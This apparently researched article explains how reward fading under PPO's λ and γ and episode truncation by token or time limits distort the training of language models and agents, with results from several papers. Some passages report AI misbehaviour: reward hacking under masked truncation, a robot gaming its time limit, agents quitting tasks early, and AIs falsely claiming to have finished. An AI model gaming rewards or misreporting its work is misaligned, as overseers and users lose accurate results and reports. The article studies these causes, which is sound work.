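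These studies trained simulated robots, game players and a tuner for another algorithm, and none reports a failure in a deployed product. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) note that a recent line of reinforcement-learning work on language models uses γ = 1, a case that most convergence proofs exclude, and they analyze it. With γ = 1, there is no preference for early reward and no missing $\gamma^t$ factor, though some training methods bring back a decay over the length of an answer.

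## Reward that fades over long answers in language-model training

The final reward can fade over a long answer even with γ = 1, the usual choice for language models. PPO has a second setting, λ, commonly 0.95, which can weaken that reward as it passes back to the early tokens, just as a discount would. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces that value to work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is noisy. A language model typically gets one reward, at the end of an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

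### How λ works

λ belongs to generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method PPO uses to compute advantages. Take an answer of $T$ tokens with a single reward $R$ at the end, and let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's estimate, just before token $t$, of the reward to come. With γ = 1, GAE starts from the change in that estimate at each token:

$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \delta_T=R-V(s_T)$$

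The advantage of token $t$ is a weighted sum of these changes from $t$ onwards:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$R$ appears only in $\delta_T$, which comes $T-t$ steps after token $t$, so its weight in $\hat A_t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}$.

| Tokens between the choice and the reward | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
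| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 |

At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, the advantage is $R-V(s_t)$, and the reward does not fade. A lower λ makes the advantage depend less on what happened long after the token, which makes it less noisy. It also makes training rely more on the critic.

Unlike changing λ, lowering γ changes the objective however good the critic is. If the critic were exact, λ would not affect the average update, because the first $\delta$ would already contain the token's full effect and every later one would average zero. So λ does harm only when the critic has errors, and the resulting fault is more like imperfect optimisation than a wrong aggregation rule.

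If the critic is inaccurate, though, λ can reverse the ranking of two choices. Suppose the first token commits the model either to checking its work, which yields a correct answer 90% of the time, or to guessing, which yields one 60% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, which arrives 100 tokens later. The critic's estimate is 0.55 before the choice. If the model guesses, the estimate then stays at 0.6, which is accurate. If the model starts checking, it stays at 0.5, which is much too low.

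| First token | Chance of success | Critic's estimate | Mean advantage, λ = 1 | Mean advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

At λ = 0.95, the correction from the final reward shrinks from an average of 0.4 to 0.002, and training moves the model towards guessing. With these numbers, training favours guessing whenever the reward is 28 or more tokens away.

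### The collapse of PPO on long answers

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance encountered a similar failure when they trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Soon after ordinary PPO training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers did not take length into account, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

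Yuan and colleagues identified two problems, one of which was a badly initialised critic. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has been trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's estimates therefore rise as the answer gets longer, whether or not the added tokens are good. If each token raises the estimate by $d$, then at λ = 0.95 these increases add almost $20d$ to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only about $8d$ to that of a token ten steps from the end. They conclude that this bias towards early tokens made the answers shorter.

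The other problem was that the reward also decayed in the critic's training. PPO commonly trains the critic towards the target $V(s_t)+\hat A_t$, in which the final reward again has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. Early in a long answer, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's earlier predictions.

Their repair, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has a part for each. Before the main training, they trained the critic on answers from the fixed starting model, using λ = 1. They also "decoupled" GAE, keeping λ below 1 for the policy but setting it to 1 for the critic. With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, the percentages correct on a single attempt at AIME were:

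| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.

The gap between 29.4 and 41.9 probably comes from noisier advantages for the policy rather than from reward decay in the critic. Another comparison in the paper kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the policy's, and the scores were 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The run with λ = 1 for both matches the run "without decoupled GAE" on three of the four reported measures and differs slightly on the fourth, a programming test, so both runs probably used λ = 1 throughout. If so, no run shows a pretrained critic learning from decayed rewards.

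The collapse in length no longer occurred once they had pretrained the critic. So the most dramatic symptom came mainly from the critic's bad starting point, and some fading in the policy's update helped. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) give some further support in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*. They also used λ = 0.95 for the policy and trained the critic on the undiscounted reward. Answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct grew longer, and its AIME score rose from 13.3 to 23.3, though they also gave the model a small reward for length.

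Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, changed the critic's λ from 0.99 to 1 while keeping the policy's at 0.99, a comparison that VC-PPO lacks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With the critic's λ at 1, training was steadier and faster, and accuracy on held-out AIME problems held up better. At 0.99, the critic had seemed accurate because it explained almost all the variation in its targets, but those targets contained its own predictions. This is good evidence, graded "trained language model in an experiment", that reward decay in the critic does damage. However, it comes from one small model at a milder λ, so we can't use it to estimate how much of ByteDance's 12.5-point gap was due to decay.

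### Short right answers and long wrong ones

λ can also affect how long answers become. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the common case in which PPO averages its loss over the tokens of an answer. Let $R'=R-V(s_T)$ be the surprise at the end, and suppose the critic's estimate changes little from token to token. The average advantage is then roughly

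$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda^{T-t}R'\approx\frac{R'}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

At λ = 0.95 and $R'=1$, this is 0.2 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.02 for one of 1,000. Training therefore reinforces the short correct answer ten times as strongly per token. With $R'=-1$, it discourages the short wrong answer ten times as strongly, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. The effect depends on dividing by $T$ as well as on λ. Without the division, either answer would get a total of about 20.

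Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. The answers grew longer as the loss fell. When they trained on problems that the model sometimes solved, answers became shorter as accuracy rose. After PPO training on eight problems, average answer length on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%.

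Both results are in the predicted direction, but neither comes from an experiment that changed only λ. Answers also became shorter under GRPO, which has no λ, so something other than λ can produce the same pattern. The formula has the grade "theorem only", and how much λ contributed to the observed lengths is uncertain.

Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless advise against λ = 1. At that setting, each token's advantage includes every later change in the critic's estimate at full weight, and their bound on the average error grows in proportion to answer length, so they expect slow or unstable training. But the bound is a worst case. The changes add up to $V(s_T)-V(s_t)$, so if the critic's estimates always lie between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1 at any length.

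Experiments conflict on which setting is safer. Yuan and colleagues found that using λ = 1 for the policy lowered performance by 12 points. Qi and colleagues found that training with an early version of their method was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99 until they restricted the critic's estimates to the range of possible rewards. The better choice seems to depend on whether noise or critic error is the larger problem in a given run.

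Fatemi and colleagues also prefer λ to γ for reducing noise. With γ below 1, even a critic that gives the same estimate $V$ at every token produces a change of $-(1-\gamma)V$ at each step, so the errors cannot all be zero.

### Separate discounts for separate rewards

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested γ itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO at λ = 1, after fine-tuning it on long worked solutions from another model. It received one reward at the end, which depended on correctness and length, and a penalty on the tokens where it repeated itself. They gave each its own discount factor:

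$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l}\left(\gamma_c^{\,l}\,r^{\text{correct}}_{t+l}+\gamma_p^{\,l}\,r^{\text{repeat}}_{t+l}\right)-V(s_t)$$

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 |

The last three rows differ only in the discount on correctness, γ. At γ = 0.99, reinforcement learning left the model worse than when it started. The model also abandoned lines of reasoning sooner. Yeo and colleagues estimated how often it switched approach by counting the word "alternatively", and the count rose as γ fell. In one attempt to solve $p(p(x))=x$, the γ = 0.99 model moves to a new idea every sentence or two and drops one because it "seems complicated".

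They attribute the result to reward reaching mainly the tokens shortly before a correct answer, which left the steps that had made the answer possible undervalued. This is consistent with the discounting, because at γ = 0.99 almost none of the final reward reaches a token 1,000 steps earlier. The experiment nearly meets all three conditions for blaming the aggregation rule, and its grade is "trained language model in an experiment". The drop in accuracy is firmer evidence than the word count, which is only a rough measure of giving up.

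The repetition penalty worked slightly better on MATH-500 with a discount, which keeps the penalty close to the tokens responsible for the repetition. No single discount factor γ would have suited both rewards.

### What developers used in 2026

Many developers avoid λ altogether. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the final reward does not fade, but decisive and irrelevant steps receive the same credit.

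Developers who keep a critic generally set γ = 1 and choose λ with more care. *TPPO* (2026), a method for reasoning models, uses λ = 1 in its main experiments. Others make λ depend on the length $L$ of the answer, an idea that comes from *VAPO* (2025):

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. At α = 1.5 the weight is 0.51, at 0.5 it is 0.14, and at 0.1 it is 0.00005. Qi and colleagues compared the options for the policy. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on held-out problems soon declined. With λ = 1, it avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

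The choice of α also offers a way to test whether fading distorts the update or merely makes it less noisy. A larger batch averages out noise but cannot remove a bias. Wei and colleagues approximate how well an update from $B$ answers lines up with the true gradient as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where 1 is perfect alignment, ν measures the noise, and $c$ is the alignment that would remain with unlimited data. Relying on an imperfect critic lowers ν but can also lower $c$. In their experiments on mathematical problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches. At α = 0.1, GRPO overtook it from 1,024 answers per update onwards. At α = 1.5 the two were level even at 4,096. The two versions of PPO differed only in α, so this is fairly direct evidence that heavy fading biases training in a way that more data does not cure.

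*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the length-dependent rule for the policy, with α = 1.5, and set λ = 1 for the critic in its experiments on mathematics with tools. The paper's method was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters.

### Fading across the turns of a long task

An agent works in turns, writing a command or tool call, reading the result, and then writing the next one. Fifty turns of 400 tokens come to 20,000 tokens. A fixed λ such as 0.95 or 0.99, applied at every token, reduces the final reward to practically nothing over that length. If a factor of 0.95 is applied once per turn instead, about 8% of the reward remains after fifty turns.

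Several methods from 2026 therefore assign credit by turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies GAE across turns, then adjusts the tokens within each turn without changing their average. *VETTA* (2026) uses one pair of γ and λ for turns and another for tokens. *TRACE* (2026) keeps GRPO's undiscounted final reward and adds a separate credit for each turn's progress. Hou and colleagues kept assigning credit by token because estimating values step by step gave worse results, but their version of GAE skips tool output, which the model did not write.

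Counting in turns does not make a discount harmless, as Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which automatic checks decide whether a task is complete. They reran the checks after every turn and rewarded any progress. The advantage combined a comparison of whole attempts, which they never discounted, with the return from each turn onwards, which they computed with γ = 0.95 or γ = 1. The shares of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, were:

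| Qwen3.5 model | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". Adding a turn that changes nothing delays all later rewards by one step, so at γ = 0.95 every earlier turn gets 5% less credit for those rewards. An extra turn spent looking something up causes the same reduction as a wasted one. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in more than 90% of cases. With γ = 1, the share was between 5% and 16% on the same attempts.

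The trained agents behaved accordingly. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

A deployer who pays for each turn might accept some loss of accuracy for shorter runs, but the discount halved success on the hard tasks to save about a quarter of the turns. The shortening follows from the formula, appeared in trained language models, and disappeared when only γ changed. This is therefore one of the clearest cases of harm from an aggregation rule, though in an experiment rather than a product. Results at γ = 0.95 varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points for the largest model. Removing the discount from GiGPO, another method that assigns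 credit within an attempt, raised completion from 57.0% to 74.4% on the largest model and from 69.8% to 75.3% on the middle one, but made almost no difference on the smallest.

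## Time limits and token limits that cut episodes short

An episode can stop because the task is over, as when a robot falls or a model gives its final answer. That is a termination. A truncation stops the episode earlier, at a step or token limit. The robot would have gone on walking and the answer might have turned out right, so the training program has to assume something about reward it never saw. (A finished chat reply counts as a termination, even if its consequences reach the user weeks later.)

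Algorithms that learn a value estimate $V$ make this assumption when they update it. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ that earns reward $r$, the algorithm moves $V(s)$ towards a target, which is either

$$y=r\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=r+\gamma V(s')$$

When an episode stops, the training target for the last step can include only the reward from that step, or it can also add the estimated value of the state reached, which is called bootstrapping. The reward-only target assigns no value to anything after the step, which is correct if the task has ended. If a limit cut the episode short, the right choice depends on how the deployer will use the system. If the system will work under the same limit, the reward-only target is correct because nothing after the limit counts. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, bootstrapping is correct, because the reward-only target would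 train the system as if the task ended at the limit.

### Robots that run out of time

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a common mistake to treat training limits as terminations. They start with problems small enough to solve by hand. In the one they call the Last Moment problem, an agent in state A can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B has no exit, and every further step there costs 1. If episodes stop after ten steps, the best plan is to wait and jump on the tenth. Suppose a deployer then lets the agent run for 100 steps:

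| Policy | Training return, 10 steps | Return in use, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Jump on the tenth step | +1 | 1 − 90 = −89 |

An agent can learn to jump at the last moment only if it can tell how much time is left. Otherwise, the best it can do is stay in A.

Pardo and colleagues' second problem is a small grid with two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. An episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. They trained three agents from random starting cells with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

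| Treatment of the three-step limit | Learned policy |
|---|---|
| Reward-only target, clock hidden | Head for the nearest goal, even if there is no time to reach it |
| Reward-only target, clock visible | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Bootstrapped target | Always head for the goal worth 50 |

The agent with a visible clock has the best policy for three steps, and the bootstrapping agent has the best one for unlimited time. The agent with the hidden clock is right for neither. From a cell not next to a goal, a third of its moves run into the limit, so it learns the value

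$$v=\tfrac23(-1+0.99\,v')+\tfrac13(-1)=-1+0.66\,v'$$

where $v'$ is the value of the best neighbouring cell. The limit has in effect lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66. By this formula a cell five moves from the large goal is worth about 7, when its true value with unlimited time is 43. A cell next to the small goal is worth 19, so the small goal wins whenever it is much closer.

Pardo and colleagues saw the same thing in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. They gave a PPO agent the remaining time as an input and trained it on episodes of 300 steps. It learned to hop efficiently and then, just before time ran out, to throw itself forward and fall, which added a little distance. They call this a "photo finish". This policy is the best one for 300 steps, but it is useless to anyone who wants the robot to keep going. An agent that wasn't given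 the remaining time did not learn to dive.

The repair in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* was to bootstrap whenever an episode stopped at the time limit, leaving the rest of the target unchanged. Even when trained on episodes of only 200 steps, the repaired agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. With a 300-step training limit, it far outperformed ordinary PPO in the plotted comparisons on Hopper and a two-legged walker. It also did much better at pushing a cube to a series of targets when trained on 50-step episodes and scored over 1,000 steps.

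This is strong evidence that the treatment of the limit caused the failures. The formula predicts shortsighted behaviour, trained agents showed it, and it disappeared when the experimenters changed the target. The evidence grade is "small test environment". However, the repair needs a reliable $V$, and an agent that always starts from the same place may never visit the states it would reach after the limit. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied states.

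### An answer cut off 520 tokens early

Most language-model training with GRPO can't use this repair, because GRPO has no value estimate to add. When an answer runs past the token limit, the checking program finds no final answer and marks it wrong.

A token limit can penalize reasoning that was about to reach a correct answer. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematical problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and generation stopped at 20,480 tokens. Suppose eight answers are correct, seven are wrong, and the last would reach the correct result at token 21,000. The limit cuts it off 520 tokens early, so it earns −1. The group's mean reward is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so GRPO gives each of the 20,480 tokens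 an advantage of −1. With a slightly higher limit, nine answers would have been correct and every token in this one would have had an advantage of +0.88, so training would have reinforced the same reasoning that it now discourages.

A token limit in training can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a long method solves 90% of problems when it has enough tokens, but half of its answers exceed the training limit, whether or not they would have been correct. A short method solves 60% and always fits. If a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong or cut-off answer scores −1, the long method averages 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 in training and the short one averages 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. A deployer who allows 32,000 tokens would get 90% of problems solved with the long method and 60% with the short one.

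When a limit cuts off a sound answer, the episode gets the same score as a wrong answer. The checker would have scored the finished answer correctly, so the problem is where the episode was cut, though one could also call it a reward error. If the deployer will impose the same limit, the score is right, because users would never receive the answer.

A simple alternative is to mask truncated answers, which means leaving their tokens out of the loss so that training neither rewards nor punishes them. *DAPO* reports that this made training much more stable. Its table of results on AIME 2024 adds one technique at a time:

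| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + masking of truncated answers | 36 |
| + more room for unlikely tokens to gain probability | 38 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 |
| + loss averaged over tokens | 42 |
| + skipping problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The step from 30 to 36 is the easiest to interpret, because those two runs are meant to differ only in the masking. Each later gain depends on which techniques were already in place. If masking and the length penalty partly fix the same instability, whichever is added first will appear to produce most of the gain. The table therefore can't show what the length penalty would do alone, or whether the last technique would add 8 points to plain GRPO. It does show that all the techniques together beat plain GRPO by 20 points.

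Small differences between rows in the table are weak evidence because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. *DAPO* averages 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise in one trained model's score but doesn't show how much the score would change if the training were repeated. Masking and penalising also treat truncated answers in opposite ways, so the fourth row may show the effect of replacing masking with a penalty rather than adding a penalty to it.

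The soft length penalty starts before the limit. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens, *DAPO* adds this to the reward for correctness:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[2pt] -1 & |y|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

| Tokens needed to finish | Total reward if correct | Total reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or fewer | 1 | −1 |
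| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |
| 21,000 (cut off) | −2 | −2 |

With the penalty, any correct answer that finishes still scores higher than any wrong one, and the reward for a correct answer still falls by 2 at the limit. But the penalty also lowers the reward gradually as answers approach the limit, so training favours shorter answers before they go over. The deployer may not share this preference for brevity. Someone who is happy to pay for 18,000 tokens has no reason to value a correct answer of that length at little more than half the full reward.

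### What happens when overlong answers no longer count against the model

At Skywork AI, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, came to a different conclusion about masking. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 12,500 tokens, and trained it at first with a limit of 8,000. About 40% of its answers were truncated at the start. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the objective splits into two factors:

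$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)\,a(x)\big]$$

$p(x)$ is the chance that an answer to problem $x$ fits within the limit, and $a(x)$ is the accuracy of the answers that fit. Training can raise $J$ by increasing either one. If 60% of answers fit and 70% of those are correct, the score is 0.42. If 90% fit and 50% of those are correct, the score is 0.45.

Over the first 100 steps of training, the model's overall accuracy rose mainly because far fewer answers exceeded the length limit. Accuracy among the answers that fit fell sharply and began to recover only later. Some of the fall may reflect a change in which answers finished, since hard problems tend to need long answers and more of these were now finishing. Either way, a developer who watched only overall accuracy would have thought the model was getting better at mathematics, when the gain came mostly from shorter answers.

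He and colleagues then compared three treatments of truncated answers. The table shows how the treatments differ in an example with eight answers, of which two are correct, two are wrong and four are truncated. It gives each answer's advantage before rescaling.

| Answer | No masking | Masked and left out of the group average | Masked but kept in the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
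| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Truncated | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With masking, an answer that runs past the limit does better than one that finishes and is wrong. The gap is largest when truncated answers are also left out of the average. With both changes, the share of truncated answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, although accuracy among finished answers improved. He et al. describe this as apparent reward hacking. Masking truncated answers but keeping them in the average gave results in between.

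The researchers tested the three models with a 32,000-token limit, which answers seldom exceeded, and all three had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Masking had brought no benefit, and the unmasked model used far fewer tokens, so they dropped masking.

Researchers at NVIDIA got a result that depended on the limit. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages with rising limits, and ran each stage with and without masking. Masking helped clearly at 8,000 tokens, when about 30% of answers initially overran, and helped less at 16,000. It made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. These are the scores after the last stage:

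| Last stage | Limit in testing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With masking | 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 45.1 |
| Without masking | 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 48.0 |
| With masking | 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 45.7 |
| Without masking | 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 48.7 |

Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of such an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so the differences on the two AIME sets could be chance. The gap of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is harder to dismiss as chance. They attribute the unmasked model's advantage to more concise answers. That would explain a gain at a limit of 32,000 tokens, but not why the model stays ahead on programming at 64,000, where overlong answers should matter less.

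The two teams disagree about masking at 8,000 tokens, although both used 7-billion-parameter models and tested them at 32,000 tokens. They used different starting models and training problems, and Liu and colleagues chose fairly easy questions for this stage. That may matter, because masking helps most when the cut-off answers would have been correct. At 32,000 tokens, an unfinished answer is more likely to be making no progress, and penalizing it is closer to what a deployer would do.

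### Short limits on purpose

Both teams also deliberately used the pressure to be brief. After the 8,000-token stage, the Skywork model averaged about 5,400 tokens on AIME 2024, down from 12,500, and its accuracy with a 32,000-token limit was about the same. The Skywork team then raised the training limit, and answers grew longer again as accuracy improved. In a separate test, a run that began with an 8,000-token limit and later switched to 16,000 matched the accuracy of one that used 16,000 throughout, about 60%, and saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

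There is good evidence that the limit caused the shortening. Penalizing unfinished answers should make answers shorter, and the trained model's answers did get shorter. They shortened less when He et al. masked the truncated answers. The evidence grade is "trained language model in an experiment". The shortening is not necessarily a fault, because a deployer who pays by the token would welcome it.

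The cost shows up on harder problems. In the NVIDIA experiments, the average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps at the 8,000-token limit, and accuracy fell with it. After 1,200 steps, the score on AIME 2024 was down only 0.7 points, and the scores on two sets of programming problems had hardly moved. On AIME 2025, which this model found harder than AIME 2024, it was down 3.8. The loss was temporary if training continued with a higher limit:

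| Steps at 8,000 tokens | AIME 2025 before the 16,000-token stage | AIME 2025 after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 51.8 |
| 1,200 | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| 1,600 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| 2,300 | 46.8 | 54.8 |

The model that skipped the short stage was ahead at the start of the next stage but behind by the end. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tight limit taught the other model to compress its reasoning, and that it could then use the extra room for harder problems. Their starting model had been trained on long solutions from a much larger model, which may be hard for a small model to reproduce. Accuracy began to recover after step 600 even though answers did not get longer.

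A short limit can therefore be a useful stage of training even if it poorly reflects what the deployer wants. A developer who stopped after this first stage would release a model that was cheaper but worse at hard problems, and a test set of easier problems might not reveal the weakness.

### Agents that wind up work before their context is full

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. An agent that writes software for hours can fill it. Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe deployed agents that hurry or stop when the window seems nearly full, a behaviour that developers have nicknamed "context anxiety".

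An Anthropic engineer, describing a system in which Claude models build whole applications, writes that some models wrap up prematurely as they near what they take to be their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, did not fix it. The team had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone with Claude Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude 4 models also suggests telling the model not to "stop tasks early due to token budget concerns".

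Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, had also seen Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished as if it were short of space in its context window, even when it had plenty left. According to Cognition, the model was the first to keep track of its own context window.

The diving Hopper robot dived only when it could see the clock, and Sonnet 4.5 could similarly estimate how much context remained. If training episodes stopped when the context ran out, an agent that tidied up and handed in partial work would have received more reward than one cut off in the middle of an edit. Training would then have favoured finishing early, and the habit could have carried over to deployment, even though compaction or a reset lets work continue there. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published an experiment that tests it. Anthropic doesn't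 name a cause in training in either of its two engineering posts, and Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of this behaviour, though it did not vary the training limit. It gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so the hardest puzzles, with 12 disks, needed 4,095. All the puzzles could be solved within the models' output limits. A panel of language models then judged whether each failure involved giving up on grounds such as lack of space.

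| Model | Share of failures that involved giving up for lack of space |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks near the bottom, although it is the model that wrapped up its work early in Anthropic's coding sessions. Refusing a long puzzle at the start and rushing towards the end of a long session may be different problems that share a nickname.

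Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. Models overestimated their token use by about 24% in attempts that mentioned a lack of space and underestimated it by 19% in the others. After allowing for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in attempts that mentioned a lack of space, and the correct answers among them were 54% longer. These results show an association but don't establish the direction of cause. The researchers asked for each estimate after the answer was finished, so a model that had just written about running out of space may have given a high estimate for that reason.

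Fine-tuning can change how often a model remarks on a lack of space, without making the model larger. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning never mentioned a lack of space. On seven-disk puzzles, a size left out of the fine-tuning, the measured rate of such remarks fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Accuracy on five-disk puzzles, also left out, rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, but it fell to 46.7% when the model was fine-tuned on all correct solutions, including those that mentioned a lack of space. The content of the training examples clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show whether token limits in reinforcement learning originally caused the behaviour.

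Early stopping can also have other causes. According to Fortune (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She concluded in April 2026 that the tool had become "lazy" and was breaking off its reasoning too soon. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also reports that AI systems stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks, which suggests that a filling context window is not the only cause.

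Early stopping near a context limit is a failure graded "deployed product", but the idea that truncation in training causes it is still a conjecture. A developer could test this as Pardo and colleagues did, by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks. One copy's episodes would end when the context filled up. The other copy would continue working after compaction, and its reward would depend on the final result. If the first copy learned to wrap up early and the second did not, ending episodes at the limit would be the cause.

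## Feedback collected before the consequences are known

In standard RLHF, an episode is a single reply, so it ends long before the user's task does. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) notes that most reinforcement-learning methods for language models deal only with this single-turn case. The user finds out whether the advice was good later, after buying a recommended television or following a suggested study plan. That outcome doesn't enter the return, and can affect training only through a rater who guesses, on reading the reply, how things will turn out.

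Developers have practical reasons for collecting feedback this early. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, points out that single-session preference labels are cheap to collect and easy to optimise for. Developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are also hard to turn into a frequent training signal.

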